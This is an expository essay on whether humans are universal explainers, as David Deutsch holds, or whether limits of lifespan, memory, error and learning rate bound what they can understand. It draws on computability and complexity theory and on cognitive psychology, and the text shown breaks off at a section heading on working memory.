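# In-Principle Universality and Resource-Bounded Competence in Human and Machine Minds

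## The claim that people can understand anything, and the reply from limited resources

A universal explainer is a mind that can create and understand any explanation that can exist. The term comes from David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, who holds that every human being is a universal explainer. On this view, people differ in kind from apes, but nothing could surpass people in the same way. An alien or an artificial intelligence might think faster than a person, but it could not have an idea that people could never understand.

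Many critics accept some version of the principle but dispute what follows from it. People die, keep only a few things in mind at once, make mistakes and learn slowly, and these limits may determine what they understand more than any principle does. In-principle universality is the claim that no explanation lies beyond a mind if we ignore limits of time, memory and accuracy. Resource-bounded competence, by contrast, is what a mind can reliably understand or do with the lifetime, memory, accuracy and learning speed it actually has.

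The discussion usually starts with a remark by the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that human brains may be unable to understand some aspects of reality, just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory. Deutsch quoted the remark in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and answered, "But that cannot be so."

### What Rees suggested

Rees has made the suggestion several times, in different forms. Writing in the New Statesman (2010), he suggested that physicists might never understand the deepest structure of space and time "because the mathematics is just too hard", and he expected research on very complex systems, above all the brain, to run into difficulty first. He also compared our position with that of a chimpanzee faced with Einstein's ideas. In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, Rees (2014) named the belief in the title as an idea ready for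 retirement. He wrote that the human intellect "may hit the buffers", though most fields have a long way to go first.

There are at least two kinds of limit here. Mathematics can be too hard for someone in the way a piano sonata is, and more years of practice or a better notation might help. The chimpanzee's trouble with relativity seems to be of a different kind. Rees also wondered whether any complex aggregate of atoms, brain or machine, could understand everything about itself, but that limit would apply to a superintelligence as much as to us, so it does not support the idea of a mind far above ours.

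The chimpanzee comparison is the main threat to Deutsch's claim, and Rees's version of it is hard to answer. The abstract of a lecture by Rees mentions concepts that human brains "(even computer-aided)" cannot grasp, so on this view a bigger computer would not help.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch takes his theory of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper. On this theory, people conjecture explanations of how the world works, then criticise and test them, and good explanations are hard to alter without spoiling them. Barnum (2012), a physicist's review of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* with the same title, explains how this leads to the optimistic view that every regularity in nature has an explanation, so problems are soluble, and that when we fail to solve one, we lacked the requisite knowledge. This leaves open whether human minds can reach all of the explanations. Deutsch's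 argument that they can has two parts, one about hardware and one about software. He laid out both in *David Deutsch*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, when Patel asked him why AIs would not be fundamentally more intelligent than humans.

The hardware half rests on computational universality, the ability to carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that a very simple imaginary machine has this ability. Deutsch treats the result as a fact about physics as well as mathematics. In an essay republished by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argued that a program on a general-purpose computer can emulate anything the laws of physics require objects to do, in as much detail as one likes, "provided it is given enough time and memory". Brains are physical objects, so such a program can emulate them too. They are also general-purpose computers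 themselves, so they have the same repertoire of computations as every other general-purpose computer. In *The Deutsch Files II*, an interview with Naval Ravikant (Naval, 2024), Deutsch says that visitors from Alpha Centauri might have computers that are faster and have more memory than ours, "but that's it".

Deutsch's answer to Patel addresses the objection that the visitors might have a special organ for concepts we lack. He said that a special organ is still a piece of computing. Suppose one region of the brain produces love, or mathematical insight, and a person is born without it. The region affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemical concentrations, so an artificial device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust would do the same job. The person who had it would then feel love or see the proof.

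So all hardware differences come down to speed and memory, and people can close those gaps by augmentation. This means adding outside memory or computing power to a mind, with anything from pencil and paper to hardware joined to the brain. Deutsch thinks that whatever technology makes an artificial mind fast can also be used to make human thinking just as fast.

There might still be a concept that people could not grasp however much hardware they had. Deutsch objects to the form of this claim rather than offering a proof against it. He wrote in the book that a realm that only superhumans can understand is no better than the Greek myth of Persephone, because anyone could invoke it to explain anything. He repeated the point to Naval (2023) in *David Deutsch*, saying that the human way of creating knowledge is "the ultimate one" and that assuming a more powerful way is an appeal to the supernatural.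 He also told Patel that a claim of impossibility needs an explanation of *why* the thing is impossible. Mathematics has such explanations, since we can prove that some propositions are undecidable, but Deutsch sees little threat even there. If the laws of physics contained an undecidable function, he thinks physicists would write it as *f*(*x*), be unable to make some predictions, and go on to study its properties.

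The hardware half is strong. Anyone who accepts that known physics is computable, and that brains run on known physics, will find it hard to say what an alien processor could do that our brains could not do more slowly. The software half is weaker, because Deutsch conceded to Patel that no experiment could prove it wrong, and because the charge of supernaturalism does not fit Rees very well. Deutsch is right that saying only higher minds could understand a mystery does not explain it, but Rees says only that a limit may exist and does not use it to explain anything. When apes were the cleverest animals on Earth, none of them could understand quantum theory, but that did not make it supernatural.

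A different objection comes from evolution. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* sides with Rees on the ground that natural selection designed us for reproducing, "not for understanding black holes or protein-folding". But what a capacity evolved for does not determine what it can do, and Deutsch (2019) suggests how this one came to be used for science. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he says that our ancestors copied one another's complex behaviour, such as fire-making, by guessing what each action was for. This guessing already required them to create explanations, and selection favoured it because it preserved useful culture. Much later, people developed physics by the same means. If this account is true, it shows that the human capacity to explain extends far beyond its original use, though not that it extends to everything.

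### Running a program and creating an explanation

Some of Deutsch's admirers treat "brains are universal computers" as if it established that "people are universal explainers". *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay in his defence, has the universality of people "fall out" of the Church–Turing thesis, the principle that a Turing machine can compute anything that is computable. Deutsch is more careful in his book. He allows that there may be other levels of universality between AI and the universal explainer, and he offers as a guess that every true AI would be a person. On the forum LessWrong, the commenter alanf cited that passage against a critic who had conflated the two universalities, since Deutsch would hardly need to mention levels in between if he thought the two were the same.

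Computational universality differs from the ability to explain anything, because a universal computer runs whatever program someone loads into it, while an explainer has to come up with explanations that nobody has supplied. An old laptop, for example, is computationally universal except that its memory is finite, but it has never come up with an explanation.

Deutsch told Patel he guessed that an ape could be programmed with a fully human intellect. This would require intricate changes at the level of neurons, and he thinks it would be highly immoral because it would create a person inside deficient hardware. But he does not think the ape's much smaller memory would prevent it, so on his account apes mainly lack such a program.

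This helps Deutsch by suggesting that brain size is not what makes a person, but it also hurts his case. If an ape's brain could run the program that understands quantum theory, then adequate hardware is not enough for understanding, and a human brain's ability to run every program does not show that it contains the best one. To block Rees's comparison, Deutsch needs there to be no program that surpasses ours the way ours surpasses the ape's. He says there is none because the power to explain arrives in a single jump and has no higher level. He may be right. He knows of no plausible argument for separate levels, and his critics have not produced a worked example of a higher one. But his view is a conjecture about explanation, and no theorem about computers establishes it.

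### The reply in premises

One can accept both of Deutsch's universality claims and still reply from limited resources. The reply concerns four quantities and does not require a higher kind of program.

Lifespan limits the total time a person has for learning and thinking. Working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, limits how much of a problem they can consider at once. The error rate per step is the chance that one step in a chain of reasoning goes wrong, and longer chains are more likely to contain an error. Learning rate is the gain in performance per practice opportunity or unit of study time, and it determines how much of a person's life each subject takes to learn.

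With those in hand the reply runs as follows.

1. A mind comes to understand an explanation only if it can learn the parts, hold together the ones that belong together, and follow the steps without a fatal mistake, all before it dies.
2. Every person has a bounded lifespan, working memory and learning rate, and an error rate above zero.
3. Some explanations demand more than those bounds allow, even in the simplest form they can take.
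4. Another mind could have much looser bounds.
5. So another mind could understand explanations that no unaided person ever will, even if in-principle universality is true.

Nobody in the debate denies the second premise, and Deutsch would accept the fourth, since he says that other computers could be faster and larger. The argument depends mainly on the third. That premise needs its final clause because explanations can become shorter. Deutsch remarked in the interview with Naval that Darwin could in a sense have written his theory on one page, though he needed a book to explain it. A proof that fills a shelf today may fit into a lecture in fifty years, once someone finds the right concepts. An opponent of Deutsch therefore cannot establish the third premise just by citing something long and difficult. But there is also no guarantee that every long explanation has a short version, and the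 theory of computation has exact results on this question.

The conclusion is also limited to the claim that some explanations could be out of reach, and a handful would be enough to make it true. The five lines above do not show whether the gap could grow as large as the ape–human gap, the difference between what apes and humans can understand and do.

### Competence and performance

Linguists drew this contrast long before Deutsch's book. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge by someone who has limited memory and gets tired or distracted. English grammar permits the sentence "The key the guard the warden hired lost opened the gate," which means that the warden hired the guard, the guard lost the key, and the key opened the gate. Most people fail to follow it at first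 hearing, and one more layer of nesting would defeat nearly everyone, though each layer obeys the same rule. Chomsky's explanation is that human memory is limited, while the rule allows any number of layers. Readers can work the sentence out with paper and a few minutes.

In-principle universality is a claim about competence in Chomsky's sense, extended from sentences to explanations. The terms can be confusing, because resource-bounded competence belongs to what Chomsky calls performance.

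The parallel supports Deutsch up to a point. It shows that a finite creature can have a capacity with no built-in limit, and that failures in practice do not refute the claim that it has one. But linguists infer competence from a grammar, a set of rules that they can write down and check against what speakers accept. Nobody has written down the rules by which people create explanations, and Deutsch himself thinks that no one yet knows how to program an explainer. Without such rules, it is hard to tell an unlimited capacity restricted by memory from one that is itself limited. Chomsky thinks that the human mind has a definite scope, and that some questions may be permanent mysteries for us.

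### Three things "people can understand it" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "can" in the sentence "people can understand X", where X is some explanation. On the *unlimited* reading, a human mind with unlimited time, memory and accuracy would eventually understand X. On the *augmented* reading, people would understand X with tools and added hardware that they could really build. On the *lifetime* reading, an actual person could come to understand X, unaided, before dying.

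In-principle universality sets aside limits on resources, as Deutsch has said repeatedly and in nearly the same words. He told Patel that people are not limited in the programs they can run, "apart from speed and memory capacity", and gave examples of these limits. He and Patel can have only so many conversations, because both will probably be dead in a hundred years. Some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. No computer could simulate the whole universe, because none would have the memory or the time. Deutsch insisted that people can see what universality is only if they separate such limits from limits of computational capacity.

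The reply from limited resources relies on the same distinction between what people can understand in principle and what they can understand in a lifetime, but it concerns the latter. It requires only that there be some X that a person cannot understand in a lifetime, which is consistent with Deutsch's theory of computation.

Deutsch's practical conclusions, however, depend on more than the unlimited reading. In the 2019 essay he addressed the worry that artificial minds might become so good at thinking that humans would be to them as insects are to humans. He answered that human brains can think anything such minds can, subject only to limits of speed or memory, "both of which can be equalized by technology". Without the last clause, his answer would allow for an artificial mind that understands in an afternoon what a person would need ten thousand years to follow, and few people would find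 that much more comforting than the insect case. So Deutsch needs the augmented reading, and he needs the augmentation to arrive in time. Patel objected on this point, doubting that anyone can expand the memory and speed of human brains arbitrarily and easily.

Rees adds "even computer-aided", so he is claiming that people could not understand some things even with a computer's help. This claim is stronger than the reply from limited resources and harder to support, because a person who still could not understand something with that help would have to lack something other than speed and memory.

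The augmented reading can also become so broad that it means very little. According to a Fourmilab review of the book, humans might in principle explain everything by persisting in conjecture and criticism, or by building the necessary tools, including computers and perhaps "our own intellectually transcendent descendents". If those descendants understand something that we do not, it seems odd to say that we can understand it. Nobody says that the common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees could understand quantum theory because some of their descendants do.

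### Who has pressed the reply, and who resists it

In June 2025 a writer under the name Axio gave the reply in a form close to the premises above. According to a published summary of the post, *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, Axio accuses Deutsch of the category mistake of confusing theoretical universality with actual cognitive performance. All Turing-complete computers can run the same programs, but nobody concludes that they are equally capable. Axio also rejects the appeal to augmentation, arguing that a radically augmented human would have a different kind of intelligence. A second post that month, *The Universality Misconception in AI*, goes further. According to its summary, intelligence lies on a continuum from chess engines through humans to an ideal universal explainer, and no finite system can be the ideal.

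The first post's argument works if its target is the claim that all people are equally intelligent. The second post's argument is partly misdirected, because Deutsch never said that a finite brain could handle infinite complexity, and his exception for speed and memory is meant to rule that out. The continuum it proposes does conflict with his view that explaining is all or nothing, but the finitude of brains does not settle that disagreement. A laptop and a supercomputer are both finite and differ only in degree, yet both differ sharply from a pocket calculator that cannot be programmed.

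Critics in online discussions of the book argue more bluntly that a limit on memory also limits which theories a mind can entertain, so a large enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in quality. Scientific American instead cites the everyday evidence that most humans, and even most physicists, cannot really grasp quantum mechanics. That evidence is ambiguous, because physicists who disagree about what quantum theory means may have reached a limit of the mind or may just not have settled the question yet.

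On the other side, Brett Hall, who often interviews Deutsch alongside Ravikant, is the best-known defender of universality after Deutsch. In *Explanations That Reach the Entire Universe* (Naval, 2021), Hall describes Deutsch's four deep theories, which concern quantum physics, computation, evolution and knowledge, as a lens for understanding anything that can be understood. Ravikant adds that "a single person, a single brain" can take all of this in. No one comes closer to asserting the lifetime reading, but Ravikant uses "understand" loosely, to mean knowing at a high level how everything works, without knowing every fact. A person might understand the four theories and still be unable to follow a particular proof or design a particular drug. *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch’s Framework and Brett Hall’s Defense*, a critic's account of an exchange with Hall, reports his protest that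 he had never said only humans are universal explainers.

Deutsch grants that people differ greatly in what they achieve. In his Oxford Martin School essay, he wrote that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. He also says that prehistoric humans had our full mental potential but lived through hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis, in which a typical generation invented nothing. Universal explainers can therefore go a very long time without explaining much. He blames the stasis on culture, saying that early societies survived by crushing new ideas, and gives no comparable weight to memory or lifespan.

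Deutsch treats slow learning the same way, and here the two sides disagree about more than wording. His exception for speed and memory can also cover lifespan and error fairly easily, since a longer life allows more steps and checking for errors takes time. Learning rate fits less well, because Deutsch attributes most differences in what people manage to learn to their ideas and wishes. As an example, he told Patel that Hall would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he will never want it enough to do the work, though nothing in his brain prevents it. Deutsch's own relatives, forced to migrate, quickly learned languages they had never wished to speak. He extended the point even to adults who cannot read an expiry date on a driving licence. If motivation and background knowledge account for most of the difference between fast and slow learners, that difference should nearly disappear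 among people who start with the same knowledge and badly want to learn.

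## What the theory of computation says about universal machines with finite time and memory

Deutsch's hardware argument depends on a machine that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has a paper tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next, given the symbol under the head and the machine's current state. Three rules are enough to add one to a binary number if the head starts at the rightmost digit. If the head reads a 1, the machine writes a 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, the machine writes a 1 and stops. These rules turn 1011 into 1100.

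A table of rules is a finite piece of text, so it can also be written on a tape. Turing showed that one fixed machine, the universal Turing machine, can read any other machine's table and input and then reproduce, step by step, what that machine would do. Universal machines can be very simple. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, mention some with fewer than two dozen rules and describe Rule 110, a row of black and white squares that change colour according to eight rules and can carry out any computation.

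Nobody can prove the Church–Turing thesis, because it uses "computable" to mean whatever anyone can do by following a definite procedure, which is an informal idea. But the rival definitions that mathematicians proposed in the 1930s all turned out to cover the same computations.

Turing based his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, which is what "computer" meant in 1936. He gave it a finite number of symbols because a person would confuse them if there were too many. Rule and Piantadosi take Turing's use of a human model as one reason to count people as universal. Their other reason is that people learn programming languages and similar systems and can reason about how those systems behave. They think a mind that was not universal provably could not do this. That claim seems too strong, since people only follow such a system for a limited number of steps, and a much weaker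 machine could do the same. But anyone who can follow a rule table and has enough paper and patience can do what a universal machine does.

### What a finite tape changes

Turing's universal machine has an unlimited tape, which no real computer or brain has. A memory of 300 squares, each holding a 0 or a 1, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible patterns, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe but still finite. A machine confined to those squares must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself. Strictly speaking, no laptop or brain is a universal machine, because each has too little memory for some programs.

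In a LessWrong discussion, *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, one critic concluded that there is no jump to universality because there is no jump to infinity. Another commenter replied that people can create more memory as they need it. The reply is correct about Turing's machine, because any computation that finishes uses only a finite stretch of tape. The tape must be extendable but need not be infinite. But universality then belongs to a person plus a growing stack of paper, which the person still has to fill and search.

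### More time and memory, more problems solved

Whether a problem is computable does not depend on how many steps or how much memory it takes to solve. Complexity theorists study how these requirements grow with the length of the input, n. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that they usually call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. He compares this to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

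In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that extra time enlarges what machines can do. The modern form of their result, the time hierarchy theorem, concerns two time limits, f(n) and g(n), where g(n) grows faster than f(n) multiplied by its own logarithm. There is always some yes-or-no problem that a machine can solve within g(n) steps and that no machine can solve within f(n) steps. The space hierarchy theorem does the same for memory, and there any faster-growing allowance is enough. Machines whose memory grows like n log n can solve problems that defeat every machine whose memory grows only like n. (Both theorems assume that a machine can work out the larger limit without exceeding it, which is true of all the ordinary ones.)

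The proof constructs a machine D that takes descriptions of other machines as input. Given the description of a machine M, D simulates M on that description for up to about g(n) steps. If M answers in time, D gives the opposite answer. D stays within its time limit, but no machine that runs within f(n) steps can solve the problem that D solves, because each such machine gives the wrong answer when given its own description.

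A simulation runs slower than the original by a factor that depends on M, so on a short description it may run out of time before it finishes. The proof avoids this by padding the description with meaningless symbols until n is large enough. The theorem therefore guarantees a disagreement only on sufficiently long inputs, which may be very long.

Unlike the hierarchy theorems, many familiar claims about hard problems have not been proved. The best known open question is P versus NP, which asks whether computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check. According to Aaronson, Kurt Gödel saw in 1956 that a fast enough method would let a machine find any proof of reasonable length and replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. The question was still open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*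 (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation about it.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, roughly, that satisfying a long list of simple logical conditions takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. OpenAI said in October 2026 that its models had disproved it, and Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reported that independent researchers were examining the claim. In November, Anthropic's Claude proved VP≠VNP, an algebraic analogue of the claim that P and NP differ, and OpenAI's models proved it less than four hours later. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), illustrates the result with two formulas that differ only in their plus and minus signs, the determinant, which can be calculated quickly, and the permanent, which can't. Because an assumed gap in difficulty may turn out not to exist, anyone who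 wants to argue from complexity theory to the limits of minds should rely on proved gaps.

### Counting with almost no memory

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, use a result about machines with very little memory. Suppose a machine can reread its input any number of times but has only a small, separate working memory. If this memory grows more slowly than log log n, where n is the length of the input, the machine can recognise only regular languages, which are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of memory states can recognise.

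"An even number of *a*s" is a regular pattern, because a machine only has to remember whether the count so far is even or odd. "Some *a*s followed by equally many *b*s" is not regular, and a machine that reads from left to right with a hundred memory states cannot recognize it. There are 101 ways to begin with between 1 and 101 *a*s, so at least two of them, say 40 *a*s and 73 *a*s, must leave the machine in the same state. If 40 *b*s follow, it will give the same answer in both cases, and one answer will be wrong. A machine with a counter can recognize the pattern. The counter takes about log n bits for a string of n letters, or about 20 bits for a million letters.

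Cantlon and Piantadosi call this a "quantum jump", in which a little more memory produces a qualitatively different ability, and they think something similar separates people from other primates. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't fit their use of it. It concerns memory that grows with the input, whereas a chimpanzee, a person and a data centre all have fixed memories, so they all fall on the same side of the threshold and would all eventually lose count. The threshold is also tiny. For an input with as many symbols as there are atoms in the observable universe, log log n is about 8.

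With pencil and paper, a person can check whether a string of any length has as many *a*s as *b*s by crossing off one of each at a time. The qualitative jump here comes from augmenting memory with paper, which supports Deutsch's view more than his critics'.

### Explanations with no short version

The reply from limited resources works only if some explanations are long even in their simplest form. The easiest way to show that something like this must be true is a counting argument. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no scheme can give every N-bit string its own shorter description. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

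Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, applies this to AI. If a decision depends on billions of numbers inside a neural network, it may have no accurate account much shorter than the network. But he sets a high standard by requiring an explanation to be 100 per cent accurate. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas without listing its molecules. Deutsch could add that a random string, such as a long list of coin tosses, contains no explanation that anyone could fail to understand.

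Proofs are a better test, because a proof does give a reason. Take a set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and consider the statement "this statement has no proof from these axioms with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". Gödel's methods can express it as an ordinary statement about numbers. If it had such a proof, the axioms would have proved a falsehood, so if the axioms are sound, the statement is true. It can also be proved from the axioms, by checking each of the finitely many shorter candidates and confirming that none of them works. But every proof of it from these axioms has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, too many for a person or any conceivable machine to read.

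Yet the last paragraph explained why the statement is true by assuming that the axioms are sound, which the axioms themselves cannot prove. Adding this assumption to the axioms gives a short proof of the statement. Deutsch relies on this kind of escape, in which a new idea makes a hopelessly long argument short. But some statements have only long proofs even from the stronger axioms, and shortening those takes a further idea, and so on without end. No single set of ideas makes every proof short. These constructions don't show whether this problem affects any explanation that people care about.

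### Doing a machine's work by hand

If we take universality literally, a person could in principle carry out a machine's computation by hand. At one step a second, a billion steps would take about 32 years without a break, or almost 140 years at eight hours a day, 250 days a year. An ordinary processor does a billion simple steps in less than a second. A neural network with a hundred billion weights performs roughly two hundred billion multiplications and additions to produce a single word or part of a word. At one operation a second, without a break, a person would need about 6,300 years to do the same.

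The clerk must also be accurate. To have an even chance of completing a billion steps without a mistake, the clerk would have to average no more than about one mistake per 1.4 billion steps. Someone who made one mistake every ten thousand steps, which would be very good, would make a hundred thousand mistakes over the whole computation. Doing every step twice and comparing the results would catch most of them, but would take another 32 years.

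Deutsch would leave the steps to a computer, and he quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." But if a computer does the billion steps, the person sees only the result, and it is not obvious that this counts as understanding.

### Running a program and understanding it

The philosopher John Searle raised the problem in 1980 with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he writes replies so good that they take him for a native speaker. But he still doesn't understand the questions or his replies. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program.

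Critics of Deutsch need only a much weaker conclusion. In *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, a commenter allows that the instructions in the room might understand Mandarin, and insists only that the man does not. The commenter adds that a small child can learn Boolean logic's rules for combining symbols with "and", "or" and "not", from which any digital computation can be built. The child can then perform any operation, but would have no idea what the rules were for and could not work out a forgotten rule again.

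Another commenter in the discussion points out that people can also understand a computation without carrying it out. The Ackermann function is a rule on two numbers that takes three lines to define. Its value at 4 and 2 already has 19,729 digits, and nobody will ever write out its value at 5 and 5. Yet a student can see within minutes why the function grows so fast. With an endless notebook and endless time, the commenter could perhaps compute the value at 5 and 5 but would still be unable to explain the result, so carrying out a computation is not enough for understanding either.

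Many philosophers have answered Searle by saying that the room as a whole understands Chinese, even though the man does not. That may be right. If a person spent a million years simulating a superintelligence by hand, any understanding would likewise belong to the superintelligence rather than to the person. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives a similar case, in which an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might in a sense come to understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

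alanf, who defends Deutsch, replies that people can't simulate what they don't understand. On this view, no artificial general intelligence will exist until people know how to write one, and once they know how, they will be able to simulate it. This argument assumes that people would write such a system line by line, but engineers train neural networks on data and routinely run networks whose inner workings they cannot explain. Human minds also came to exist without anyone knowing how to write one.

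The better reply appeals to augmentation, and the commenter who used the childhood example largely accepts it. If someone gradually joined new hardware to the commenter's brain, so that thoughts ran freely across old and new parts, the additions would become part of the mind that understands. In that sense the commenter's future self "could come to understand anything", though it could not come back and explain everything to the present one. On this account, a pencil or a data centre extends a person's understanding only if its results get back into the person's own thinking in a form they can use.

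Aaronson has a different reason to think that the time and memory a computation uses matter to understanding. He supposes that two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one of them is satisfied that the other is conscious. Then a table could list every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable next reply beside each. The table would be far too big for the observable universe, but it is finite, so in principle a very simple machine could pass for a person by looking up its replies. Few people would say that such a table understood anything. A program that gives the same replies and fits inside a skull cannot list them all, so it has to exploit the regularities in them.

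If this makes the difference, it is a problem for in-principle universality. A mind with unlimited time and memory could rely on the table, so ignoring limits on resources may mean ignoring part of what understanding is. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) applies the point to Searle's room, and concludes that the room is impossible because nobody could search an exponentially large rulebook fast enough to fool the people outside. This argument rules out only a room that uses a table, because Searle's man could instead follow a compact program and still not know Chinese.

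### How learning enlarges a small mind

Rule and Piantadosi wrote their paper against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that nobody ever learns a new concept. He took concept learning to mean forming and testing hypotheses. To test the idea that a "dax" is anything small or red, a learner must already be able to think "small or red", so the learner changes only their beliefs about the word. Fodor concluded from this argument that even the concept of a carburettor is innate.

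Rule and Piantadosi start with a mind that has universal primitives, which are basic operations that can be combined into any computation. If that mind had no limits, it could already express every computable concept, so learning could not extend its range. They think people have universal primitives but tight limits, so learning can extend the range of concepts they can consider. For example, a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once cannot express a concept that takes six, such as ABCDEF. But it can form ABC and name it X, form DEF and name it Y, and then think XY, which takes up only two places. This is chunking, the packing of several items into one named unit that takes up a single place in working memory. It lets the mind consider the six-symbol concept as a hypothesis, which it could not do before.

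Fodor accepted that looser limits might let a mind express new concepts, but he found such limits theoretically uninteresting. They are, however, central to the dispute over universal explainers. Two people with identical brains, both universal, may be able to think different things today because they have learned different chunks. Deutsch would call that a difference in software and would probably welcome the example, since it shows a mind getting past its memory limit by learning.

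Chunks can also contain other chunks, so with five places and ten levels of naming, a single thought can stand for 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, basic symbols. A small working memory therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on what a mind can express. But each chunk takes time to learn. If no part of that ten-level thought repeats, it needs about 2.4 million separate chunks, and a person who learned ten a day would take almost 670 years to learn them all. Parts usually do repeat, and a good notation uses this to reduce the number of chunks needed. Still, a mind that chunks well is likely to be limited by its lifespan and learning rate rather than its working memory.

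One way chunking might fail is that a problem might not split into smaller ones. Formally, this never happens, because in combinatory logic, another universal system that Rule and Piantadosi describe, every step applies one thing to one other thing. Whether people can split their problems this finely has to be tested by experiment. Psychologists use the term relational complexity for the number of variables a person must consider together because the problem cannot be split further.

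The other is that a mind might have too little memory to start learning. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that neither AB nor ABA shows the repetition in ABAB, so a learner with room for three items would never see it. They tested this with a computer model that searches for a program shorter than the sequence it must reproduce. The model began to find such programs only when it could use more than four or five items. With fewer, even an ideal learner could do no better than memorise, and would have no reason to form one chunk rather than another. The exact threshold depends partly on which operations the modellers built in, because a very short command for "repeat twice" would lower it. But the example shows how a small difference in memory could determine whether learning starts at all, which the log log n theorem does not show.

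### Comparing two finite minds

Yampolskiy draws the strongest conclusion about superintelligence from this theory. He argues that people will fail to comprehend some of a superintelligence's explanations, just as simple machines can't recognise patterns that more powerful kinds of machine can, because people and a superintelligence are in practice "not in the same class of automata". He grants that they would be in the same class if they had infinite time, but argues that a machine holding a trillion items in short-term memory would seem to people, who hold about seven, to have infinite memory.

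The theorems do not support this. A trillion is a fixed number, so a machine with a trillion places belongs to the same class as one with seven. The hierarchy theorems also ignore constant factors by design. A Turing machine can always use a tenth of the tape by packing ten symbols into one larger symbol, though it then needs a bigger rule table. Theorists therefore treat memory limits of n and 10n as the same limit, and by that standard a mind with a million times our memory is no different from ours.

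A few exact results apply to machines of fixed size. A left-to-right machine with six memory states cannot determine whether the number of *a*s in a string is a multiple of seven, but a machine with seven states can. So more memory always makes something new possible, though no one would call the new ability in this example an explanation. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved that a circuit able to determine whether any statement of up to 610 symbols in a certain logical language is true would need at least 10¹²⁵ components. That limit would apply to a superintelligence as well as to us.

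Growth rates can be misleading about how long a method takes in practice. Aaronson notes that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential and one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, yet the exponential one would be much faster in practice. It remains faster until the input is about thirty trillion symbols long. He defends the distinction between polynomial and exponential because such cases rarely come up, but the constants can still determine whether a method finishes within one lifetime.

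A person who took one step a second for eighty years would take about 2.5 billion steps. A mind that used the same methods and lived equally long, but was a million times faster, would take about 2.5 quadrillion.

| Steps needed for a problem of size n | Largest problem the person can finish | Largest problem the faster mind can finish |
|---|---|---|
| n | 2.5 billion | 2.5 million billion |
| n² | 50,000 | 50 million |
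| 2ⁿ | 31 | 51 |

If understanding gets harder in the way the last row does, a mind a million times faster would get only slightly further than we do. The writer Ramez Naam used similar reasoning to argue that AI would not race away from its makers, since most interesting problems become steeply harder as they grow. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which is largely a reply to Naam, Gwern objects that the theorems leave out constant factors, and that many of them concern exact answers in the worst case, which few tasks demand. Gwern reports that even the travelling salesman problem, which Deutsch mentioned to Patel as sometimes intractable, has been solved exactly for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, people had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible.

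*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on what AI or people can do, which is probably too strong. Replying to Gwern online, lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, accepted the standard caveats but pointed out that many problems are hard in practice and have theoretical reasons to be hard. For example, AI might never predict chaotic systems really well. On problems like that, people and machines would perform fairly similarly because neither could make much progress.

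No one knows which row of the table understanding belongs in, and the row may well differ from one explanation to the next. Nobody has defined "understanding an explanation" precisely enough to prove how the time or memory it requires grows. Theory alone can show that two universal minds may differ enormously in what they manage in a lifetime, but not that people and any particular machine do differ that much, or that the difference would resemble the one between apes and people. Those questions depend on how many items each can hold in mind, how often each makes mistakes and how fast each learns, all of which have to be measured.

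## Experiments on human working memory and error

The best-known estimate of how many items a person can hold in mind is seven, from a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller. In a memory-span test, an experimenter reads out digits at about one a second and the listener repeats them in order. Most adults manage about seven. Miller noticed a similar number in a different test, in which people heard a single tone and had to say which of a known set of pitches it was. They made many mistakes with large sets, and their answers carried only as much information as error-free answers for a set of about six pitches. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, he asked only cautiously whether the match was more than a coincidence.

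### From seven to about four

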